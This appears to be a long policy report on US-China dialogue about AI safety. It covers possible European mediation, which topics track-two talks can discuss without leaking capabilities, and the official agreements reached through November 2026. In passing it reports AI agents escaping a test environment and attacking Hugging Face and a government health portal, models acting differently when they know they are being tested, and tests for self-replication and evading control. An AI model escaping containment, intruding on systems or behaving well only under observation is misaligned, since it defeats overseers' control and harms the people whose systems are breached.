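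Britain could copy some of this. Its safety institute has approached Chinese organisations before, and joint testing on a harmless subject would give it a working relationship with a Chinese laboratory. The EU would find this harder, because it also has a law to enforce.

### Whether Europe can mediate

A mediator does more than host: it carries proposals between the sides, and each side has to believe that it is not working for the other. Some objections to Europe as a mediator are stronger than others.

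Europe has few frontier developers. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that all the companies able to train the largest models were in the United States, London or China. Google DeepMind, the leading London laboratory, belongs to an American company. The economist Alicia García-Herrero calls Europe "non-existent" as a dialogue partner on AI. Her view appears in both The Business Times and The Brussels Times, so the two articles are not separate evidence.

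Europe's lack of leading frontier AI developers need not prevent it from mediating. Singapore has no leading frontier developer either, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue mediates on weapons it does not build. A mediator may even seem fairer if it has no companies competing to develop AI. The lack of developers matters more when governments exchange information about AI incidents, because most incidents will start in American or Chinese companies and Europe will have little to offer in return.

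A more serious problem is that the EU regulates the companies it would have to bring together. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has pointed out that EU law already requires companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and limit the risk of losing control of a model, according to Reporter.gr's *Ανοίγει την Πέμπτη (17/9) η συζήτηση για θέσπιση παγκόσμιων κανόνων*, a Greek article relaying Politico. If her officials chaired a private meeting where Anthropic and DeepSeek discussed their failed safety tests, both companies would wonder whether an admission might lead to an investigation, and their lawyers would probably tell them to say nothing. The law covers model evaluation and incident reporting, which gives Europe something to propose, but García-Herrero sees no willingness in Washington or Beijing to use it.

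Europe's alliance with the United States is also an obstacle to mediation. In June 2026 Washington offered the EU an AI partnership as part of its competition with China, according to Investor.bg's *САЩ предлагат на ЕС АІ партньорство*, a Bulgarian report based on Bloomberg. The EU and several member states had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to counter China's influence over critical raw materials. Some European capitals distrusted the offer, especially after Washington restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models that month. But resentment of Washington leaves Europe in dispute with both sides rather than neutral.

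Before the Bletchley summit, Chatham House asked whether Britain could mediate while treating China as a systemic challenge. At the summit, Britain persuaded China and the United States to sign the same text, but then discussed model testing with its allies in a session closed to China. It has kept talking to both governments since, but there is no publicly known case of Britain carrying an AI proposal from one to the other.

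Private organisations in Switzerland have the strongest case as European mediators, because the country is outside the EU and does not enforce EU law. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue has brought Chinese and American experts together on military AI, though it has yet to show comparable results on frontier models. European governments have had less influence. In September 2026 Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on AI law, said that international cooperation needed both the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed slowing AI development on 16 September, and eight member states backed a call at the United Nations to control frontier models. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington the following week and did not take up either proposal.

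## What can be discussed, and what could go wrong

Organisers of a dialogue need subjects that matter to both sides but won't help anyone build a more dangerous system. These aims often conflict. In Jay Kimmel's 2026 poll, former American officials and track-two participants rated the risk that AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons as one of the best subjects for official talks. But experts from rival countries should be especially wary of telling each other in detail how to test a model for that risk.

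Most research on suitable subjects comes from people who want dialogue to work. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author on two of the papers discussed here, works for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS. Kimmel did his research as a fellow at GovAI. These researchers are open about the risks, but a sceptic would probably have first asked whether to talk at all.

### Subjects that give little away

In May 2024 Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) looked for subjects that track-two participants could discuss without leaking sensitive information. They worried about proliferation, meaning that talks might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with stronger offensive abilities, or with abilities that have both helpful and harmful uses. They also worried that participants might reveal how capable their country's systems are against their government's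 wishes.

Guest and Williams sorted possible subjects into seven themes. For each one, they asked whether a useful discussion would require unpublished technical details or unpublished information about capabilities. Their answers rest on reasoning and earlier research, and they did not measure how much had leaked from past meetings. They also did not address espionage against attendees or how large a safety benefit would justify a leak.

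| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own rules | Lessons from audits, red-teaming and risk assessments | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| National regulation | Whether one regulator works better than several | Dangers that unreleased models have already shown |
| International rules | Red lines and possible new institutions | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
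| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | When researchers should hold back a publication | How a company protects its model weights |
| Routes to catastrophe | Published research on accidents and misuse | Faults in unreleased systems |
| Technical safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour, or making systems less inclined to seek power | Methods that also make a model more useful |
| Model tests | How to organise independent tests, and how to test whether a model could evade human control | How to test for offensive skills, such as knowledge of biological weapons |

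Participants can also reveal information indirectly. If an American mentions that her company has started testing for a particular danger, her listeners may conclude that its newest model is close to posing that danger. They could be wrong, but they might still report that conclusion back home.

It is unclear whether such revelations would make an AI race more dangerous. IAPS cites one formal model in which more information about rivals increases the danger, and another in which it does so only if a small technical lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Guest and Williams therefore rely mainly on national security to explain why governments might want secrecy.

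They considered it safer to share tests for evading human control than tests for offensive skills, because a rival could hardly use a model's disobedience as a weapon. This distinction is less convincing now, because the OpenAI models that escaped a testing environment in July 2026 went on to attack Hugging Face, and breaking out of one network probably takes many of the same skills as breaking into another. IAPS had already warned that methods for testing whether a model can copy itself might help people build better AI agents in general.

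### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in what governments and companies had already written. It draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its domestic audience.

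The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked every passage about a type of risk or a way of governing AI. They adapted their categories from the AGORA database. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether the countries' views in each category overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how consistently different people applied the categories, so another team's results might have differed in places.

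The overlap was strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. Both countries also favoured using AI to improve safety, and consulting with experts and companies. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits and registration, and weak on privacy, liability and restrictions on inputs such as chips and data.

The differences over weapons show what "moderate" can mean. CAICT, the Chinese state-affiliated evaluator, tested models for content on hazardous chemicals as one type of prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much more a model would help someone make a weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese safety standard referred to chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft omitted the reference.

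On audits, American companies had promised to let outsiders test their systems, while Alibaba suggested a neutral third party if a company could not do the testing itself. Both countries were moving towards registration, but for different reasons. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, while the Chinese system covers services that could mobilise public opinion.

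The study is already dated. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from federal executive documents, above all Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Chinese policy has changed too. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The two countries' experts probably have more common ground on loss of control than the 2024 documents suggest, although the Chinese framework is guidance, not law.

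Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments discuss tests for national-security risks and ways to keep powerful models from non-state groups. They thought standards bodies should handle the reliability of commercial products. They suggested newer ideas for track two, such as thresholds based on computing power, registration systems and the use of AI to test other AI. They also pointed out that dialogue isn't necessarily most valuable where there is common ground. A meeting on reliability could go smoothly and still do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risks.

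### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel asked thirteen people with experience of such talks to rate twelve subjects from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Seven of the raters were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other six were involved in track-two work on AI safety. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China talks can fail. Value meant how important the subject was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

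The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed on its feasibility. The former officials put feasibility above 50% only for nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful about nearly every subject and also considered the subjects more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four subjects ranked highest: weapons risks from current and near-future models, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The first three are similar to those the IDAIS scientists chose for their London declaration.

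The poll is too small to rank the subjects precisely. If one of seven people changes a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average moves by more than half a point. Kimmel also found the former officials through his own contacts, and the track-two participants through contacts and referrals. A gap that appears on nearly every subject is unlikely to come from one unusual rating, but it could reflect whom he knows.

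Another possible explanation is that the groups were thinking of different obstacles. Scientists who have discussed biological safeguards with Chinese colleagues know that both sides can understand the problem, while former negotiators remember that China suspended military talks in 2022 and know that the next crisis could end an AI dialogue, however good its agenda. If so, more technical preparation will not resolve the difference between the groups. Before taking proposals to a ministry, organisers should instead show them to former negotiators and ask what each government would have to give up.

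The former officials could also be too pessimistic, since much of their experience predates the AI security incidents of 2026. They were all American, so the poll does not measure how Chinese negotiators would rate the same subjects.

### How a safety discussion can help a rival

Safety research can produce dual-use information, which helps make AI safer but could also make it more dangerous or more competitive. For example, IAPS notes that training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes the model easier to steer, which reduces some risks but also helps users get what they want from it. If an American researcher explained an unpublished improvement to this method, a Chinese developer could use it to build a safer chatbot or a more obedient hacking assistant.

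*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint work could backfire. It could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets outside AI, because experts estimating the damage from an AI cyberattack may need to know where a country's digital infrastructure is weak. Finally, a partner could sabotage the work, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

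The researchers judged shared protocols and research on verification to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and model evaluations. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verification is also relatively safe because it can be limited to confirming what a developer has declared, such as how much computing power it used to train a model.

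Even verification carries some risk. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may notice how its security works, and a partner who helps design the verification tool could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, is more optimistic about evaluations. It includes them among the areas where rivals can cooperate without giving up much of a competitive edge, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. The comparison works well for standards and incident reports, but less well for tests of weapons knowledge, because sharing those could help someone make a weapon and sharing a report about a faulty engine would not.

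A closer precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly benefited, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Few AI safety methods are as easy to separate from the system they protect.

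### Testing for biological risk

If American and Chinese experts met to compare how their countries test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could safely discuss whether and at what stage developers run such tests, who does the testing, and how much access outsiders get. They could also explain how results are reported and what a developer has to do after a bad result.

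Experts could usefully compare how they test models without showing each other the test questions. One side might count how often a model refuses forbidden questions, while the other measures how much better people perform a task with the model than with the internet alone. A model that refuses 98 out of 100 questions would do well on the first kind of test, but the two it answers could be the ones a weapon-maker needs.

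Participants should not share test questions and answers, because these may contain dangerous knowledge and a developer who knows the questions could train a model to pass without making it safer. They also should not say which steps an unreleased model handled well, because a rival would learn what the model can do.

The most sensitive part is the methods testers use to bring out a model's hidden abilities, because someone who wanted help with a weapon could use them too. Testers may use special prompts or extra training, since ordinary conversation might not reveal everything a determined user could get from the model.

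Thresholds are harder to classify. The experts could discuss a rule that a model is too dangerous if it doubles a beginner's chance of completing a hazardous task. But if a Chinese participant asks why the limit is double and not triple, an honest answer might depend on unpublished experiments.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would go further than IAPS. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he wants the two countries to share approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens. If direct technical exchanges prove too risky, he would have them discuss broader approaches to testing instead. He would also limit track two to less sensitive subjects and leave the rest to officials. This makes sense because private experts often cannot know what their own government considers secret.

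### Safeguards for organisers

Guest and colleagues recommend clear rules against sharing technical details that could make AI more capable. Organisers should vet participants for willingness to follow them, and keep the discussion as conceptual as possible. They could also leave out researchers who work directly on making frontier models more capable, unless their presence would be particularly valuable.

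A meeting without these researchers may misjudge what a proposed test can detect. A reasonable compromise is to invite people who work on safety at these companies and build technical sessions around published papers. Someone in the room also needs enough technical knowledge to notice when an answer is becoming too specific.

Some advice on sharing security information within the AI industry also applies to unofficial dialogues. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what is in scope, such as incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and what is out of scope. It also recommends different levels of access and enforceable restrictions on how recipients use the information. Unofficial dialogues can easily agree on scope in advance. Enforcing restrictions is much harder, because an American organiser has no practical way to find out that a Chinese participant has passed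 on a secret, or to punish them for it.

Guest and colleagues think people should not overstate the danger of leaks. Researchers can already publish an idea they want to spread or present it at a conference, and they have no reason to be careless in front of a rival with one they want to protect. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries. If Washington's accusations about distillation are even partly true, Chinese developers have learned far more from using American models than they could from a two-day meeting.

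A meeting can also backfire even if nothing leaks. Guest and colleagues have repeatedly seen people hear about catastrophic risks and become more interested in building powerful AI themselves. They suggest that facilitators keep returning to safety and avoid dwelling on military uses, because doing so encourages participants to think about winning. Participants may also damage their careers if people at home see them as too friendly with an adversary.

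### American objections

Some American critics think Beijing uses dialogue to gain time and knowledge. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation at the official talks in Geneva in 2024, told NPR that the Chinese side was courteous but sought geopolitical advantage and chose not to take the risks seriously. Ryan Hass blamed the failure of the talks on poor diplomatic preparation. Center fears that Beijing could now leave Americans to argue about slowing down while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

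Kimmel describes a related complaint, that long negotiations delay changes to a status quo that suits China in some fields. A slow dialogue does the United States little harm if American companies keep training models and the government keeps enforcing export controls. The complaint is much stronger if officials postpone a sanction or a safety rule to keep the talks going.

Dialogue also gives Americans information about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, calls it a way to see where China is going with AI (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good answer to American critics, but she also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which could persuade a Chinese expert not to take part.

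Another objection is that the two sides can accept the same text but understand it differently. Chinese, for example, uses the same word for safety and security. Experts can reduce the problem by agreeing on procedures. A commitment to test whether a model can copy itself to another server leaves less room for interpretation than a commitment to keep AI controllable. The experts also have to agree on what counts as failing the test, since two countries can test for the same danger and measure different things.

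Critics also point to broken promises, such as the 2015 pledge on cyber theft. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, argued against a joint slowdown on the grounds that it would be impossible to check whether China kept a commitment on AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His point is strong against a slowdown, because many verification methods are still at an early stage. It is weaker against an exchange about testing, which doesn't require either side to rely on a promise.

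Kimmel accepts many of the complaints about China but does not think they rule out cooperation. He would leave export controls to existing economic talks and accept that the two governments will never agree on censorship. That still leaves threats to both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons.

### Chinese objections

Many people in China suspect that safety is a pretext for holding the country back. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to Chinese state television, has told its readers that Washington might use talks on safety to hold back Chinese technology. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping both called for AI to remain under human control and objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

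These suspicions have some basis. The US government has used national security to justify blacklists and export controls. OpenAI and Anthropic call for cooperation with China on safety, but both restrict access to their products there and want the United States to protect its lead.

Some safety proposals would also preserve that lead. Kimmel mentions one called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. If both stop at the same time, the country that is ahead will keep its lead. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where he thinks China is racing for parity because it does not want to negotiate from a weaker position.

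Thorbecke answers that the talks should look for guardrails both sides can accept, not try to make China follow American rules. A Chinese participant could check whether a proposal does this by asking how much it would restrict American companies. A rule requiring every frontier developer to test for self-replication would affect both countries, but one for open-weight models alone, like some of the proposals in the London declaration, would fall more heavily on Chinese developers, even if there were good safety reasons for it.

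A second objection is that the United States is asking for help with safety while its chip controls deny Chinese companies the best hardware. Sheehan, Kimmel and Thorbecke want to keep safety and chip controls separate. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips, because a half-hearted concession would not produce serious safety work.

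That answer suits Washington better than Beijing, because the export controls stay in place if nobody discusses them. The subjects may also be impossible to separate completely, because some proposals for verifying how much computing power a developer uses rely on mechanisms built into AI chips. A Chinese official could reasonably regard an American chip that reports on its user as another form of export control.

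A better reply is that China needs protection from these dangers regardless of which chips its companies can buy. Some Chinese figures with government ties make a similar case for talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing in September 2026 that the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

### Improving safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel", which he had already proposed at Concordia AI's forum in 2024. Each country would make its own systems safer because its security requires it, regardless of what the other does. The two would warn each other about new threats and share good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities, but would not have to adopt the same rules.

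Suppose Chinese researchers discover that some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, and describe the warning signs to American colleagues. An American laboratory could look for the same signs in its own models and improve its tests. It would not have to tell the Chinese researchers how its models did, and neither government would have to sign anything.

China and the United States each have something to offer. Technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, while China has four years of experience with detailed AI regulation, including compulsory registration and testing. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how Chinese regulators update technical standards and label AI-generated content. He does not want Washington to copy the Chinese system, because much of it conflicts with American values on free speech and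 the limits of state power.

He also thinks that participants can gain confidence in each other's understanding without trusting each other's intentions. An official who claims to test for self-replication but can't explain what would count as failure probably hasn't thought much about it. A detailed answer is decent evidence that someone has done the work, but much weaker evidence that a company would delay a profitable model because of a bad result.

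As an example of a technique worth sharing, Sheehan describes one that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He would probably want even adversaries to use it. This reasoning is hard to apply because, as with the Shanghai laboratory's one-to-one rule, safety and capability have no common unit. The effect on capability may also become apparent only after the other side has used the technique.

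China and the United States already respond to similar risks with different rules. Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators that kind of access, though American law does not require it. Under Sheehan's approach, the two countries could compare what each method detects without deciding which one everybody should use.

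Outsiders can follow some of the progress, which can be much faster in research than in company practice. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

Parallel work is best suited to measures that a country would want anyway, and helps less when safety requires a costly delay. If an American developer needs six more months to make a model safe and expects a Chinese competitor to release a similar one in three, it will lose customers by waiting. Knowing that the competitor also runs safety tests doesn't solve this problem. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

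Even so, a more ambitious agreement looked unlikely in September 2026. A week before the summit between Trump and Xi, Samm Sacks, who had attended several unofficial meetings in China that summer, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought the two presidents only needed to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would make further work politically possible.

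## Government agreements and what unofficial talks contributed to them

The American and Chinese governments have reached three understandings on AI since 2024. They agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments would open a communication channel for AI incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. Experts in unofficial talks had proposed something similar to each of these, but the governments had their own reasons to agree, and few of the officials involved have explained how the understandings came about.

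### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China put its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, with technical agencies in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The two delegations announced no joint projects or rules.

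That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The Geneva talks did not resume after Donald Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing. Generalists had run the talks without involving institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. This may have made the talks easier to drop, but a new president's different priorities could be enough to explain the lapse.

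Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The White House made no matching announcement, though Bessent and Trump both discussed the idea in interviews. Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but said he wanted some.

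Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China, but they did not take place for about four months. Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. The meeting was apparently part of the trade round described in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round, under their trade consultation mechanism. Trade negotiators had taken over responsibility for the subject from diplomats.

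### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House then listed the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

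On 10 November Bessent described his plans in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed that they would set up a direct line for serious incidents. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

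Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit, as the journalist Michelle Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

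The two governments' accounts of these meetings differ:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks, in which the US raised the misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks, in which China objected to restrictions on its AI sector |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | No formal announcement of a dialogue; Bessent spoke of a protocol against proliferation to non-state actors | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI |
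| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents; "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Closer coordination against AI safety risks, with AI always under human control |

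The September accounts agree on substance. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the White House added that the presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but that the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI". The choice of term could cause problems if anyone drafts a joint text. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a literal reader could decide that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a hospital network was not an "SI incident". Nobody has suggested that either government reads it that way.

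The accounts of Shenzhen differ more seriously. Global Times (2026) gives the Chinese version, which includes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), in The Epoch Times, quotes Trump on "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but the White House did not answer the newspaper's request for more detail. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, the evidence for it is one American official's account of a private conversation.

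Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. At first he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If a general ordered an attack on a naval base and drones then chose their own targets without human approval, the attack would satisfy the later version, because a human launched it. It would break the first version if choosing a target counts as a military decision.

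TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The US military is also moving towards more autonomy. Frudd reports that it announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended.

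Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS had suggested that Washington and Beijing extend their nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers, including Russia. The declaration was an obvious opportunity to do so, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no provision on AI.

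It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting or whether the presidents' conversation was meant to serve as the next exchange. The two leaders' next chance to put something in writing is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. AI will have to compete for time there with tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

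### How military contacts resumed

The best-described case of an idea passing through unofficial talks into an official agreement is the return of military talks after 2022, which was not about AI. Sarah Beran told NPR, in an interview carried by KPBS, that her team at the National Security Council prepared that return by trying out ideas in track-two meetings.

Beran's account is more useful than most because she worked on the government side. Think-tank participants usually don't learn what happens to a proposal after they hand it over, but Beran knew what officials wanted to find out and what they did afterwards. She also makes the modest claim that the private experts did not have to persuade the US government of anything, because the government had supplied the ideas.

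Beran does not describe how the Chinese participants responded or whether their answers changed the American offer. Beijing might have agreed to similar terms without any unofficial contact, since it had its own reasons to repair relations before the summit. To find out, one would need to compare the ideas her team floated with its later offer, and know what Chinese officials heard from their own experts in between.

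The contacts have continued under a new US president. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Chinese and US naval officers also met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. This suggests that both militaries find regular contact useful, though it does not guarantee that either would answer a call from the other in a crisis.

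### Who was behind the nuclear pledge

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, went much further, telling NPR that the 2024 nuclear pledge was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He knows what the experts discussed, and the timing is consistent with his claim, because the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had accepted the principle before the Lima meeting.

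But Shanahan took part in the unofficial talks himself, and he does not name an official who took the idea from them. He also does not say what Beijing's position was before the experts discussed the principle, or when it changed. There are at least three other explanations for the pledge.

The first is that keeping a human in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons was already American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Unofficial talks therefore did not need to persuade Washington. If the talks made a difference, they probably did so by making the idea acceptable in Beijing or by helping to find wording that both presidents could use.

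AI Safety in China offers another explanation, crediting the official Geneva talks with producing the agreement later that year. This claim is as hard to verify as Shanahan's, since the talks ended without a joint statement and the newsletter does not explain how they led to the agreement. Officials may have settled the wording in other meetings before Lima. If they did, the Geneva talks and the unofficial ones could both have helped.

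Finally, the pledge required neither country to give up much. Neither president is likely to want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and the pledge restricts little else. China's government had also already warned, in a 2021 position paper on military AI cited by War on the Rocks, that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and upset the global balance. The unofficial talks had started two years before that paper, so they could have influenced it too, but Chinese officials could just as easily have reached the conclusion themselves.

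Several kinds of evidence would help decide between these explanations:

- **Drafts of the Lima wording.** If the first draft came from the State Department and closely followed existing American policy, the unofficial talks probably contributed little to the text. If it used a phrase that first appeared in a track-two memo, Shanahan's case would be much stronger.
- **Reports to governments.** Officials' notes on the summaries they received from Brookings and Tsinghua would show whether anyone used them.
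- **Chinese officials.** Someone in the foreign ministry or the military could say who recommended accepting the pledge, and why. This is the most valuable testimony because Beijing's decision is the one that needs explaining.
- **American negotiators.** They could say when Beijing first signalled that it would agree, and whether they had used private experts to test the idea. Beran might know, but NPR quotes her only on the military contacts.

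Shanahan's claim that the pledge was "only possible" because of the unofficial talks is too strong for the available evidence. The talks may well have given Chinese experts a clearer understanding of the principle and an argument for it at home. The existing American policy and the pledge's modest demands are better documented, and together they could explain the result.

### Where the incident channel came from

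Unofficial proposals resemble parts of the 2026 arrangement quite closely. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents. She also suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, which Bessent promised in November. On 14 May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. She wanted both sides to share information and rejected any system that would simply fit China into rules Washington had written.

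Some of the ideas had come up earlier in unofficial talks. In 2024, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice called for national authorities that would report incidents through an international body. In October 2025, American and Chinese delegates to the National Committee's digital-economy dialogue recommended official talks on making safety tests compatible. The IDAIS meeting in London concentrated on the threat from non-state actors a month before Bessent emphasised it in May 2026.

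These similarities show that the ideas were available, but not that Bessent got them from the experts. Hotlines between rivals have existed since the Cuban Missile Crisis. War on the Rocks notes that the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to communicate about cyber crises as well. An American official looking for a way to handle AI incidents could have copied that arrangement. When Xiao made her proposal, she may also have known that Beijing would welcome it. No official has given an account of the incident channel like the one Beran gave of the military contacts.

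Real incidents probably did more to get the channel onto the agenda. When Bessent described the planned talks in May, he focused on keeping powerful models from non-state actors and mentioned a big jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, American officials were proposing a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of incidents.

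In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The July attack meant that officials had to plan for a danger Xiao and Cai had already described. The experts' proposals may have helped officials decide what to do, but the attack gave them a reason to act soon.

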